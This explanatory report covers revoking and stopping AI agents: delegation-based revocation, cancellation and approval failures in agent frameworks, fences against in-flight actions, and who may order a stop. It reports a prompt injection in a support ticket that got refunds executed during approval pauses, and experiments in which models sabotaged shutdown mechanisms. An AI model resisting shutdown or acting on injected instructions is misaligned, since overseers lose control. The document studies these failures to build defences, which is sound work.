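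The measurements mostly fit the formula. With the recommended settings, the longest delay was 39.2 seconds. In a family of 49 agents across four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, and the limit was 20. One test with three levels took 8.16 seconds when the limit was 8, so a company should allow a little extra time. Deochake also gave one worker a hidden instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker obeyed and tried ten more calls, but the check refused all of them.

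The guarantee depends on clocks and keys. If the database's clock runs 30 seconds slow, B can keep acting for up to 70 seconds. Beyond that, Deochake no longer considers the guarantee valid. If the clock runs fast, the database refuses healthy agents.

The database also needs A's public heartbeat key before any network failure. The matching private key must stay in a secure enclave, because a thief who had it could keep signing heartbeats until somebody told every service to reject them. Owen must also make sure he has stopped the program that signs the heartbeats, because if it runs separately from A, ending A's main process would leave B and E authorised.

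Because E is A's grandchild, the database has to check every heartbeat in the chain above E before accepting its request. If it checked only B's, B could keep E authorised after A had stopped. The published checking procedure covers one parent's heartbeat, although Deochake says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the family.

The design also looks weak for a company that wants one identity per agent, because the parent calculates its child's private key. Parent A could therefore sign as child B, and the log would name the wrong agent. It would be safer for B to generate its own key and give A only the public half. The heartbeat check should still work with this change.

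The scheme also lets a parent cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But the same heartbeat works for all of a parent's children, so C could pass its copy to B. To stop B alone, Owen should use a fence.

Lost heartbeats can stop healthy agents too. In a simulation with 10% of messages lost, the check wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, because a child had to miss four heartbeats in a row before losing access. If delivery fails completely, every child stops after about 40 seconds, whether or not anyone has revoked its parent.

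### Keeping an agent that has another parent

Deochake assumes that each child has one parent. If agent C works for both A and D but its credential depends on A's heartbeats, stopping A also stops C's work for D. C could hold a second credential tied to D, but the scheme has no rule for deciding when one parent is enough.

Databases have had such a rule for fifty years. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a system in which users can pass on their access to a table. If a user withdraws a grant, the recipient keeps access only if another chain of grants leads back to the table's creator without depending on the withdrawn one. Two users therefore can't keep their access by granting it to each other, and the same rule would prevent two rogue agents from doing so.

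Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply this idea to agents that belong to different companies. VERA, which appeared in August 2026, revokes an edge in the delegation graph instead of an agent or a token. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path still connects it to a trusted starting point, which is Owen in this example:

`agents that lose authority = agents reachable before the revocation − agents reachable after it`

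Here is what the rule gives for the example graph:

| Edges that Owen revokes | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| A → C | None |
| D → C | None |
| A → C and D → C together | C |
| Owen → A | A, B and E |
| Owen → D | D |
| Owen → A and Owen → D together | A, B, C, D and E |

Owen stops A by revoking the edge from himself to A. This removes the only path to B and E, but C still has a path through D.

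Suppose Owen learns that A and D both run on a faulty model, and he revokes both. If the software calculates each revocation separately from the original graph, it stops A, B and E for the first and D for the second. C stays active because each calculation still counts C's other parent as active. The software has to either remove both edges before it looks for surviving paths or handle the revocations one at a time, updating the graph in between. The mistake is easiest to make when two systems process revocations in parallel.

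To test how often this matters, Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four edges. Combining the results of the single revocations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, and never more than five agents. They designed the graphs to contain many shared agents, so the 21% doesn't measure how often a company would have this problem.

Their prototype also recorded workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 records and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several parents. They then revoked one parent's edge in 320 cases where another parent remained. VERA kept the shared agent in all 320 cases, whereas a method that stopped everything below the revoked edge always stopped that agent too.

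These perfect scores show that the software follows the rule, but not that the rule suits every company, because Liu and colleagues used the same rule to decide which answers were right. The repeated runs add little, since each combination behaved the same way every time. The more useful result is that shared agents appeared in about half of the combinations, so a company shouldn't assume that its delegation graph is a simple tree.

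### When another parent isn't enough

VERA's rule lets either A or D alone authorise C, so it would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from both. Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different rule.

The rule also has to apply to each permission separately. If A let C write and delete entries but D let it only write, C should lose the power to delete when A stops.

Even then, C may still have a list of jobs from A. Suppose A told C to copy 200 measurements from a faulty spreadsheet. The database still accepts C's writes because of D, so C could finish A's work under D's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call this laundering. Their remedy is to record which authority each job uses. When A loses its authority, a job from A can continue only if D's authority independently covers exactly the same operation and the system explicitly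 moves the job to it. (Proving that no work remains under A's authority is a further problem.)

Griffiths and Wade offered a simpler version called labelled grants. A grantor could attach a label to a permission, and the recipient could pass the permission on under that label. If the grantor withdrew the permission, everyone further down the chain lost the labelled permission, even if the recipient held the same permission from somebody else. Tarrant could label everything C does for A with the number of A's job.

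Whether B should keep its permissions also depends on why Owen is stopping A. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, contrast an employee who changes jobs with one who has abused their access. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee gave to others when that employee moves, but to remove them after abuse. If Owen is only replacing A with a newer version, he could authorise B directly so that it can carry on.

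If an attacker has hijacked A, however, keeping C running may be unsafe. D's authority over C is intact, but C may have read harmful instructions from A, and no revocation rule can detect that. Owen should pause C itself until somebody has checked it, even though this delays D's work.

### Heartbeats and VERA compared

| | Heartbeats | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 41 seconds with the recommended settings | About 2 milliseconds to find the affected agents among 2,000, and about half a second to verify the proof, plus delivery time |
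| Connection needed | Regular heartbeats must reach the child, but the checking service can be offline | The revocation must reach the checking service |
| Other companies | Their services need the parent's public key in advance | Companies sign and share records of delegations |
| Unrelated work | Stops C unless it has a separate credential from D, and stops healthy agents if heartbeats fail | Keeps C working for D |

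Liu and colleagues measured how long VERA takes to work out and verify who has lost authority. That time excludes delivering the revocation, which they left to another system. If the parts database never receives the revocation, it will keep accepting B until the token expires. They suggest allowing for both the token's lifetime and the delivery time. With a five-minute token and ten seconds for delivery, B could make 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 writes, compared with 82 under heartbeats.

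For Tarrant, heartbeats look better for agents that can do damage quickly and have only one parent. VERA suits agents that several others share, especially if stopping them would interrupt other people's work. The two could also be combined. The parts database could accept C as long as C presented an unbroken chain of fresh heartbeats through either A or D. C would then keep running after losing one parent and stop after losing both, without any revocation message. Neither paper tests this combination.

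A company can also limit how many actions a credential allows. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this because revoking a chain of tokens that services check offline remains "largely unsolved". In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, a credential limited by time allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations after revocation, while one limited to 50 operations allowed 50.

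The advantage disappeared in a simulated bank with ten slower agents and three levels of delegation, because slow agents take longer to use up an allowance. Limiting the number of operations allowed about 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with about 30 for a time limit and about 15 for notifying the agents immediately. Each agent has its own allowance, so the total also grows with every sub-agent. An allowance of 50 writes would suit E, which Owen can't always reach, but forty agents with the same allowance could make 2,000 writes in total.

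### What a partner company must log and accept

What Kessel must do to support heartbeats depends on where E acts. When E writes to Tarrant's database, Tarrant checks the heartbeats and Kessel only has to get them to E. But if Tarrant also authorised E to read Kessel's order system on its behalf, Kessel's system would have to check them. It would need the heartbeat keys for the whole chain in advance, an accurate clock and software that refuses old heartbeats. Deochake added the scheme to three styles of agent framework with 14 to 18 lines of code. Kessel would probably find the commercial risk harder to accept than the technical work, because a broken connection to Tarrant would stop E within about 40 seconds.

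VERA requires more records. Tarrant signs the delegation from B to E, and Kessel signs a complete list of the delegations that E has accepted. Without that list, somebody could hide one of E's other parents and make E appear to have lost all its authority. The companies also need each other's public keys, a signed list of all agents with the relevant permission, and a revocation log that nobody can shorten or rewrite without being detected.

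Kessel must also accept that a change inside Tarrant can stop its own agent. If Owen revokes his delegation to A, E loses its authority, even if Kessel has never dealt with A. A system that follows revocations only within Tarrant would not stop E. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such a system left agents active in all 880 cases where a revocation's effects crossed a company boundary.

Sharing these records reveals business information. If E also fills in catalogues for one of Tarrant's competitors, the list of E's parents could expose that relationship. VERA can send a proof instead of the whole graph, but the proofs were about two-thirds the size of the full record. Liu and colleagues measured this disclosure but did not solve the privacy problem.

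Whichever scheme the companies choose, they need to record more than who has access now. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that two systems can have identical current permissions and still need opposite decisions after the same revocation. C can write to the database whether its authority comes from A alone or from both A and D, but it should keep that access after A is revoked only if its authority also comes from D. With five agents, at least 1,024 different sets of grants can produce the same record of who can currently reach whom.

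Kessel should therefore log each delegation with its own number, the agent that granted it, the permission, the expiry time and the earlier delegation it depends on. It should also log when each revocation arrived and when its systems began to enforce it. Ordinary software can store all this cheaply. An agent's memory is a poor substitute for this log. When Choi and colleagues gave four language models only short extracts of the history, the models answered at most 2 of 16 pairs of cases correctly. When the models also received a trusted answer from the authorisation system, they answered 15 or 16 pairs correctly.

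Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes logs from several companies consistent or lets an auditor match them up. Tarrant and Kessel would have to agree on their own log format and a way to deliver revocations. The Shared Signals Framework could carry the revocations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a login service send another company a signed order to end an account's session.

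The contract should set a time limit for acting on such an order. Tarrant can test it by revoking a harmless delegation while E is offline, then checking whether Kessel's systems refuse E when it comes back online.

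## Actions that still take effect after a stop

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop actions that are in flight, meaning that the agent has issued them but they haven't yet taken effect. If Owen stops Tarrant's buying agent, withdraws its credentials and confirms that its processes have ended, one of its orders could still reach a supplier a minute later. The order may have been waiting in a queue, or a tool may have been halfway through placing it.

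Agent frameworks such as LangGraph have controls to pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or end it after a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls really make actions wait or stop.

### How Khan tested six frameworks

The paper, from July 2026, covers six open-source frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each control, Khan wrote a program containing little more than the control and an action. The action was a function that added a line to a log where a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. No language model took part, so any failure had to come from the framework.

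Before running the tests, Khan fixed what would count as a failure:

- An action runs while the framework is waiting for a person's decision, so a rejection comes too late.
- An action runs a second time when a paused run resumes.
- An action takes effect after the framework has reported that the run is cancelled.
- An action takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout.

The frameworks don't formally promise to prevent all this, but Khan argues that their documentation and the names of the controls imply that they will. According to LangGraph's documentation, for example, developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". Most readers would take that to mean the whole run waits.

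### Four timelines

Suppose the buying agent plans to move an order for valves from Kessel to a cheaper supplier. It plans two actions for the same step, and only placing the new order needs Ruth's approval.

- 10:00:00: The framework pauses the new order and asks Ruth to approve it.
- 10:00:00: In parallel, the agent cancels the old order with Kessel.
- 10:04:00: Ruth rejects the new order, and Tarrant now has no valves on order at all.

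The pause holds back only the branch that asked for approval, while the other branches in the same step finish. Ruth couldn't prevent this by answering faster, because the framework can't accept her answer until the step ends. When Khan ran a version with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

An action can also repeat when a run resumes:

- 10:00:00: In a single step, the agent orders 200 valves and then asks Ruth to approve the delivery charge.
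- 10:05:00: Ruth approves the charge.
- 10:05:01: The framework restarts the step from its beginning, and the agent orders another 200 valves.

A cancelled tool can finish anyway:

- 10:00:00: The agent calls a tool that places an order on a supplier's slow website.
- 10:00:05: Owen cancels the run, and the framework reports that it is cancelled.
- 10:00:12: The tool places the order.

Here the tool was running in a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but didn't interrupt it.

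A timeout can mislead people in the same way:

- 10:00:00: The tool starts placing an order, with a limit of 30 seconds.
- 10:00:30: The framework reports a timeout.
- 10:02:00: Ruth assumes the order failed and places it by phone.
- 10:02:10: The tool's order goes through as well.

### Which frameworks failed

| Framework | Action runs during approval | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
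|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval | Not tested | Yes | Action lands before a late timeout report |

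All five implementations that ask for approval before an action let a parallel action through. Two of them are versions of LangGraph, so the result covers four independent designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no earlier approval step for an action to bypass.

The clean results show that several of these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work, so they don't repeat it. OpenAI's won't apply its own time limit to a tool it can't interrupt. Cancellation also worked in three of the Python frameworks when the tool was asynchronous, which lets the framework interrupt it while it waits. But an operator pressing "cancel" can't see how the tool was written, and in JavaScript even asynchronous tools finished after the cancellation.

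To check that the approval failure didn't depend on a few hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on the Python version of LangGraph. All 577 actions that were parallel to the approval request and in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A developer using LangGraph can therefore avoid the problem by placing the Kessel cancellation after the approval instead of alongside it.

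Moving to a more robust workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions, but a parallel action still ran during an approval, and some actions still took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it prevents this, so Khan doesn't count these results as breaches of its documented guarantees.

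*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions for the program around a model into a checklist. One item requires a stop to take effect everywhere. Joshi's own program failed this item, even though it had passed a test confirming that no new tool or request starts after a stop.

### How often live models trigger the failure

A parallel action can take effect while another action awaits approval only if the two are issued together. Khan measured how often real models issue them together, using three tasks especially likely to make them do so. Four models each ran the tasks 300 times on LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Whenever a model issued the actions together, LangGraph let the sensitive one through.

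The overall rate of 18% is a poor guide to ordinary work because Khan chose the tasks. In a wider set of ten tasks, also written for the study, GPT-4o issued such a combination in 14% of runs and Claude in 4%. Khan also used τ-bench, an existing benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where both models usually looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made several changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

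Whether a model issues several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that plainly needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and telling the team about it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. Moving an order from one supplier to another also plainly needs two separate actions.

An attacker can also cause the combination deliberately. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and showed the ticket to four models, 100 times each. In 121 of the 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside some lookups, and all of these refunds went through while the framework was waiting for approval.

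There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public bug reports about related failures, including repeated work and cancelled runs that carried on. None described an action that took effect while a person was still deciding, although that person might not have noticed. The study covers only six frameworks, in the versions available in mid-2026, and most of the larger tests used LangGraph. It leaves out closed commercial platforms because outsiders can't run these tests on them. GPT-4o, which leaked most, is now an old model, and newer ones may group their actions differently. The framework tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model.

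### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends the gate the number of the run, a name for the action and a note of whether it needs approval. The gate then releases the action, holds it or refuses it:

- It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides, and keeps refusing it after a rejection.
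- It refuses an action that it has already released once in the same run.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run, however late the request arrives.

In the valve example, Tarrant would have to mark cancelling an order as needing approval, because the gate lets through any action without that mark. The gate would then hold both actions until Ruth decided on each. The agent could still read prices and stock levels in the meantime.

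The name must also stay the same when a step restarts. "Order 200 valves, purchase order 5512" would work because the restarted step produces the same name. If the framework generated a random name each time, the gate would treat the repeated order as a new one.

With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live-model runs. Khan also tested the gate in 20 simulated customer-service conversations to see whether it blocked legitimate work. It released all 20 changes the agent requested and typically delayed each by 1.1 milliseconds, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the delay to roughly 10 milliseconds, which is still negligible for an order or a payment.

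Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs them may take much longer than writing them. The repair depends on complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate, and a single forgotten tool can act without the gate's approval. Khan's strongest answer is to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails visibly the first time it is used. Tools that can affect the outside world through shared files need further restrictions.

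Tarrant's payment service already does much of this for payments. It requires a signed approval for each payment and accepts each approval only once, so a parallel step in the framework can't bypass these checks. The buying agent is more exposed if its orders and cancellations rely on the framework's own pause. Even a perfect gate can't recall an action it has already released, such as an approved payment that the bank is still processing.

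### Proving that nothing is left in flight

Owen may have good evidence that an agent has stopped, yet an action it started may still take effect. Suppose the buying agent has reserved 200 valves at Kessel and queued a message that will turn the reservation into an order. When Owen stops the agent, the framework acknowledges the cancellation, the login service confirms that the token is revoked, and the server no longer lists the process. But the message is already in the queue, and a separate worker program picks it up and places the order using its own credential.

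Zhu and Wang open their September 2026 paper on revocation with this counterexample. Owen's three observations are all true, but none concerns the message. Stopping the worker as well would be too broad if it also handles orders for other agents, which is the same problem that VERA addresses for shared agents.

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter test, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, in this case Owen's grant to the buying agent. The authority is quiescent when it can no longer cause any new action in the systems covered, and when those systems have accounted for everything still outstanding at the stop or accepted afterwards. Other work can continue under other grants. To reach this state, the systems go through five steps:

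1. A permanent central record marks the grant as withdrawn. Nobody can issue new credentials or delegate further under it.
2. Each system that the agent could affect installs a fence against the withdrawn grant.
3. Each system produces a receipt for every outstanding action that it accepted before its fence.
4. The systems match every message sent under the grant with what happened to it.
5. A separate checker combines this evidence into a verdict.

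The central record doesn't stop actions the agent has already set in motion, so the fences are essential. Suppose Owen orders the stop at 10:00:00 and Kessel's system installs its fence four seconds later. If the system accepted an order from the agent at 10:00:02, that order stands and needs a receipt. If another order arrives at 10:00:05, the system refuses it, even if the agent sent it at 9:59. Each system relies on the sequence of events in its own log, so the companies' clocks don't have to be synchronised.

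Messages in transit need separate treatment because Tarrant's system may report that it has nothing left to send, and Kessel's that it has nothing waiting, while the order is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message its own number and require exactly one recorded outcome: a named job accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces. Comparing the totals sent and recorded isn't enough. If Tarrant sent messages 41 and 42 and Kessel recorded 42 twice, the totals would match even though message 41 was missing.

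The checker can return three verdicts:

- Quiescent means that every fence is in place, every outstanding action has a receipt and every message has an outcome.
- Not quiescent means that the evidence shows something still live, such as an open reservation.
- Indeterminate means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting longer never changes a verdict from indeterminate to quiescent. If Kessel's system can't install a fence or list its pending orders, Tarrant will see the same thing whether or not an order is about to go through. No checker could tell the difference, so Owen would have to phone Kessel.

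Companies would probably get an indeterminate verdict often at first, because many outside services give customers little of the evidence needed to confirm a stop. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, for example, a cancellation request is an attempt and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. An indeterminate verdict is still more useful than a false "stopped", because it can show Owen which supplier to call.

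Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 17 cases. The most informative ones gave the same late action to different kinds of stop. In each, a worker program had already scheduled the action before anyone tried to stop it:

| Kind of stop | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Central record without a fence | 1 | Yes |
| Central record with a fence | 2 | No |
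| Central record with a fence, then a restart | 1 | No |
| Central record with a fence, plus a program holding outdated information | 1 | No |

Other cases left a job open, left a message in transit or removed a required piece of evidence. The system labelled the unfinished work "not quiescent" and the missing evidence "indeterminate". All 17 results matched what the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker confirmed the results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

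The tests ran on one computer with no real suppliers, banks or cloud services. They support the claim that the fence stops the late action, but they don't show that outside companies would provide honest, complete receipts. Zhu and Wang also argued that ending a process or revoking a token isn't enough, but they inferred this from the design and didn't measure it.

### Work based on a stopped agent's mistakes

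A stopped agent can also leave bad data behind. Suppose the catalogue agent wrote that a certain valve comes in boxes of ten when Kessel sells it singly. Owen stops the catalogue agent at 10:00. At 10:30 the buying agent, which read the entry earlier that morning, orders a tenth of the valves it needs. The buying agent places the order under its own authority, so fencing the catalogue agent does not block it.

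*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for this problem. The software records what each agent reads, writes and sends. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the record forward to find the work that used that output, which the paper calls tainted. It can then pause all the tainted work, or look for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps tainted work away from protected actions, such as placing an order. The second option may let the rest of that work continue.

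The selective option has to act while the agents are still running. It first places blocks around the tainted work and adds broader temporary ones if time is short. Once every computer has confirmed the blocks and sent its records up to that point, Airlock removes the temporary blocks it doesn't need. Airlock also accounts for how long each block takes to arrive. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version that ignored timing let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through.

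In one test, a faulty schedule reached an assistant that controlled a desk lamp. When the alarm came late, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong commands already, and 13 more were still preventable. Across all the test workloads, 76 actions were still preventable when the alarm came, and agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't yet run, so clearing the queue of issued actions would have achieved almost nothing.

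Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls built into Agent2Agent (A2A) software and LangGraph. The second column of results shows how much unaffected work survived without anyone having to repeat it:

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
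| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective option | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The gap between Airlock's two options was too small in these tests to rule out chance. It became clear only when faulty agents spread errors very quickly. In that case, full quarantine kept 54% of the unaffected work, while the selective option kept all of it. Full quarantine is simpler and needs fewer messages, so it seems the better default for a company like Tarrant.

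The researchers also tested Airlock with language models in a physical smart home, in 161 runs across six model set-ups. Without Airlock, agents that had read a corrupted calendar switched on the wrong lamps and posted wrong announcements, but when it was in use, no wrong action followed the alarm. When the corrupted calendar had reached the main planning agent, quarantine stopped the household assistant from responding at all, while the selective option let it answer five of six questions correctly.

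In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the alarm and identified the faulty output for Airlock. A real company would often notice only a strange order and have to work backwards to find the fault. The tests also assumed that no agent was trying to evade the controls. Airlock's central record-keeper had trouble keeping up beyond roughly ten agents, and with 63 it fell nearly a minute or more behind. Airlock prevented every harmful action after the alarm in only one of the 22 runs at the larger scales, although it correctly did not report the fault as contained. Tarrant has five agents, but the forty copies of its reading agent at the end of the quarter might already be too many.

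### Stopping and undoing

Even if a stop works perfectly, Tarrant still has to deal with whatever the agent did before it. Zhu and Wang's verdict covers only new actions, so it can be "quiescent" while a wrong order is on its way from Kessel's warehouse.

Returning the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't reverse those actions, and it can repeat them. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, restoring an earlier state in LangGraph made agents redo 111 tasks and repeat 25 outside actions. The framework had restored its own record of the work, but the lamps and other systems had already received the commands.

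What Tarrant can do afterwards depends on the action:

| What the agent did | What Tarrant can do |
|---|---|
| Changed a description in the parts database | Restore the earlier version |
| Reserved valves at Kessel | Release the reservation, perhaps for a fee |
| Paid the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back, which the supplier may refuse |
| Emailed confidential prices to a competitor | Ask for the email to be deleted, with no way to make sure |

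Only the first of these undoes the original action. In the others, Tarrant takes a new action to offset the old one, which is called compensation. Database researchers developed a systematic version, the saga, for long jobs that can't be reversed as a whole. A saga divides the job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For a purchase, it might cancel the delivery first and then release the reservation.

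Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate job that needs its own authorisation. A person or another agent should do it, since the buying agent has just misbehaved and Owen has withdrawn its credentials. They should work from the outside systems' receipts, because some of the buying agent's orders may never have gone through. Refunding a customer who never paid loses money, although cancelling an order that never existed is harmless. Each compensating action also needs a fixed name, as in Khan's gate, so that a crash doesn't lead to two refunds.

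Some outside actions happen in stages, which gives a company a chance to intervene before the damage is permanent. For example, a card payment often starts with an authorisation that reserves the money, and a later capture takes it. Khan recommends treating each stage as a separate action and usually requiring approval for the one that can't be reversed. If the approver rejects the capture, the money isn't taken, but somebody still has to cancel the authorisation to release it.

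No later action can retrieve the confidential prices, so actions that can't be undone need a check before they happen. For actions that Tarrant can offset, it is usually best to confirm the stop first, because a message still in the queue could trigger another order for the valves just after somebody cancels the first. A wrong payment is an exception, and Owen should contact the bank immediately, even if the verdict is still indeterminate, because the chance of getting the money back may shrink with every hour.

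## Who may order a stop, and what a wrong stop costs

Tarrant can't pay a supplier while its payment-approving agent is off, so an extortionist or an angry former employee who could stop that agent at will would have real power over the company. Tarrant has to guard the kill switch about as carefully as its payments. But the safeguards can't slow the switch down, because a rogue agent may do more damage with every minute of delay.

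### Authenticating the order

The agent Ash obeyed a stranger's order to shut down because the stranger was using its owner's display name. Perez argues that a system should check who issued a stop order and whether that person may order that stop. For example, Ruth might be allowed to pause the agents that work for her in accounts but not the catalogue agent.

At Tarrant, Owen could log in to an administrator's console with his security key and sign an order containing:

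- the agent's exact identifier and generation number;
- the response he wants, such as a pause or full revocation;
- his name and his reason;
- the time, and a number that works only once.

The two numbers keep an attacker from saving a genuine order and using it next month to stop the repaired agent.

A stop order should go to the login service, the tool gateway and the systems the agent can change, and never to the agent as a message. If an agent obeyed stop orders it received as text, anyone could shut it down by hiding one in white text on an invoice it reads.

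An agent might also ignore a genuine order to stop. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. So stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation. A gateway, for example, can block the agent's requests whatever the model writes. Owen can still give the agent a few seconds to save its work, as long as the stop goes ahead even if the agent doesn't reply.

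The console needs a backup too, in case a runaway agent has overloaded the login service. Tarrant could keep a second security key that works directly with the gateway.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Railways gave many people the power to stop a train. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, made engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen carry detonators, small charges that clip to the rail and explode under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

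Aviation regulators can set strict conditions for a restart. In March 2019, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It set no return date in advance, and lifted the order in November 2020 after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again.

A company can combine the two approaches because a needless pause usually does less harm than a careless restart. Tarrant may lose an hour of work if an agent is paused needlessly, but a careless restart puts a rogue agent back in charge of payments. So Tarrant could let anyone in accounts pause an agent that works for them, let Owen revoke any agent, and require approval from both Owen and the internal auditor to reinstate one. As with the detonators, silence should never count as permission to restart.

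Making stops easy does invite misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. Railways fine people for this but keep the alarms within reach. Tarrant can identify who misused a stop more easily than a railway can, because its stop orders are signed, whereas an escalator button doesn't record who pressed it.

People also fail to use a stop they have. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. In Perez's collection of AI incidents, a stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 cases where nothing stopped the system. Tarrant's staff need to know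 they may pause an agent and that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.

Stopping every agent at once is riskier, because an attacker with one stolen account could halt the company. It seems reasonable to require two people to order such a stop, provided two are always on call.

### When most alarms are false

Software can stop an agent faster than Owen can, but it will often stop the wrong one. Suppose a larger company runs 1,000 agents. An agent-day is one agent working for one day, and one agent-day in 10,000 is rogue. The company's detector catches 95% of rogue agent-days and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a good detector. If every alarm stops an agent, the daily results are:

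```
rogue agents        = 1,000 / 10,000         = 0.1
correct stops       = 0.1 × 0.95             = 0.095
false stops         = 999.9 × 0.005          ≈ 5
share that is right = 0.095 / (0.095 + 5)    ≈ 1.9%
```

The company would make about five false stops a day and one correct stop every ten or eleven days. Fewer than 2% of its stops would be correct, because normal agents far outnumber rogue ones. For half the stops to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 normal agent-days.

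A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also catches 95% of rogue agents and wrongly confirms only 0.5% of the false alarms. The company would then make one false stop every 40 days, and about 78% of its stops would be right. If the second check made similar mistakes to the first and confirmed 20% of the false alarms, the company would still make one false stop a day, and only about 8% of its stops would be right. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, a company that uses one model to check another should measure how often the second confirms the first's false alarms before relying on it.

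Frequent false alarms also make people worse at recognising a real one. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for choosing a response. The company makes about 53 false stops for each correct one, so stopping automatically is worthwhile when:

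`harm prevented by a correct stop > 53 × cost of a false stop`

If a false stop costs £200 in delayed work, a full stop is worthwhile when a correct one would prevent more than about £10,500 of harm. Holding the agent's outgoing payments for ten minutes might cost only £5, so that would be worthwhile for harm above about £260. This is the main argument for graded responses, since a response that costs less needs weaker evidence to justify it. Similarly, a passenger alarm on current train carriages applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to somewhere safer.

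Some harm is serious enough to justify stopping the agent at once, even on evidence this weak. A fraudulent payment of £18,400 passes the £10,500 test. So might an attempt to delete the only copy of the company's accounts or to send confidential prices outside the company. Waiting five minutes for Owen's opinion would be a poor choice if the agent can do something irreversible in seconds.

Perez suggests making fewer actions irreversible. A bank transfer can wait before it settles, a deleted file can stay recoverable, and an email can sit in an outbox. A person can intervene in the meantime, so a mild response may be enough. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, since a delay can itself be dangerous.

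With the same detector, Tarrant's five agents would trigger a false alarm about every 40 days and a correct one about every six years, so the people on duty when a correct alarm comes may never have seen one before.

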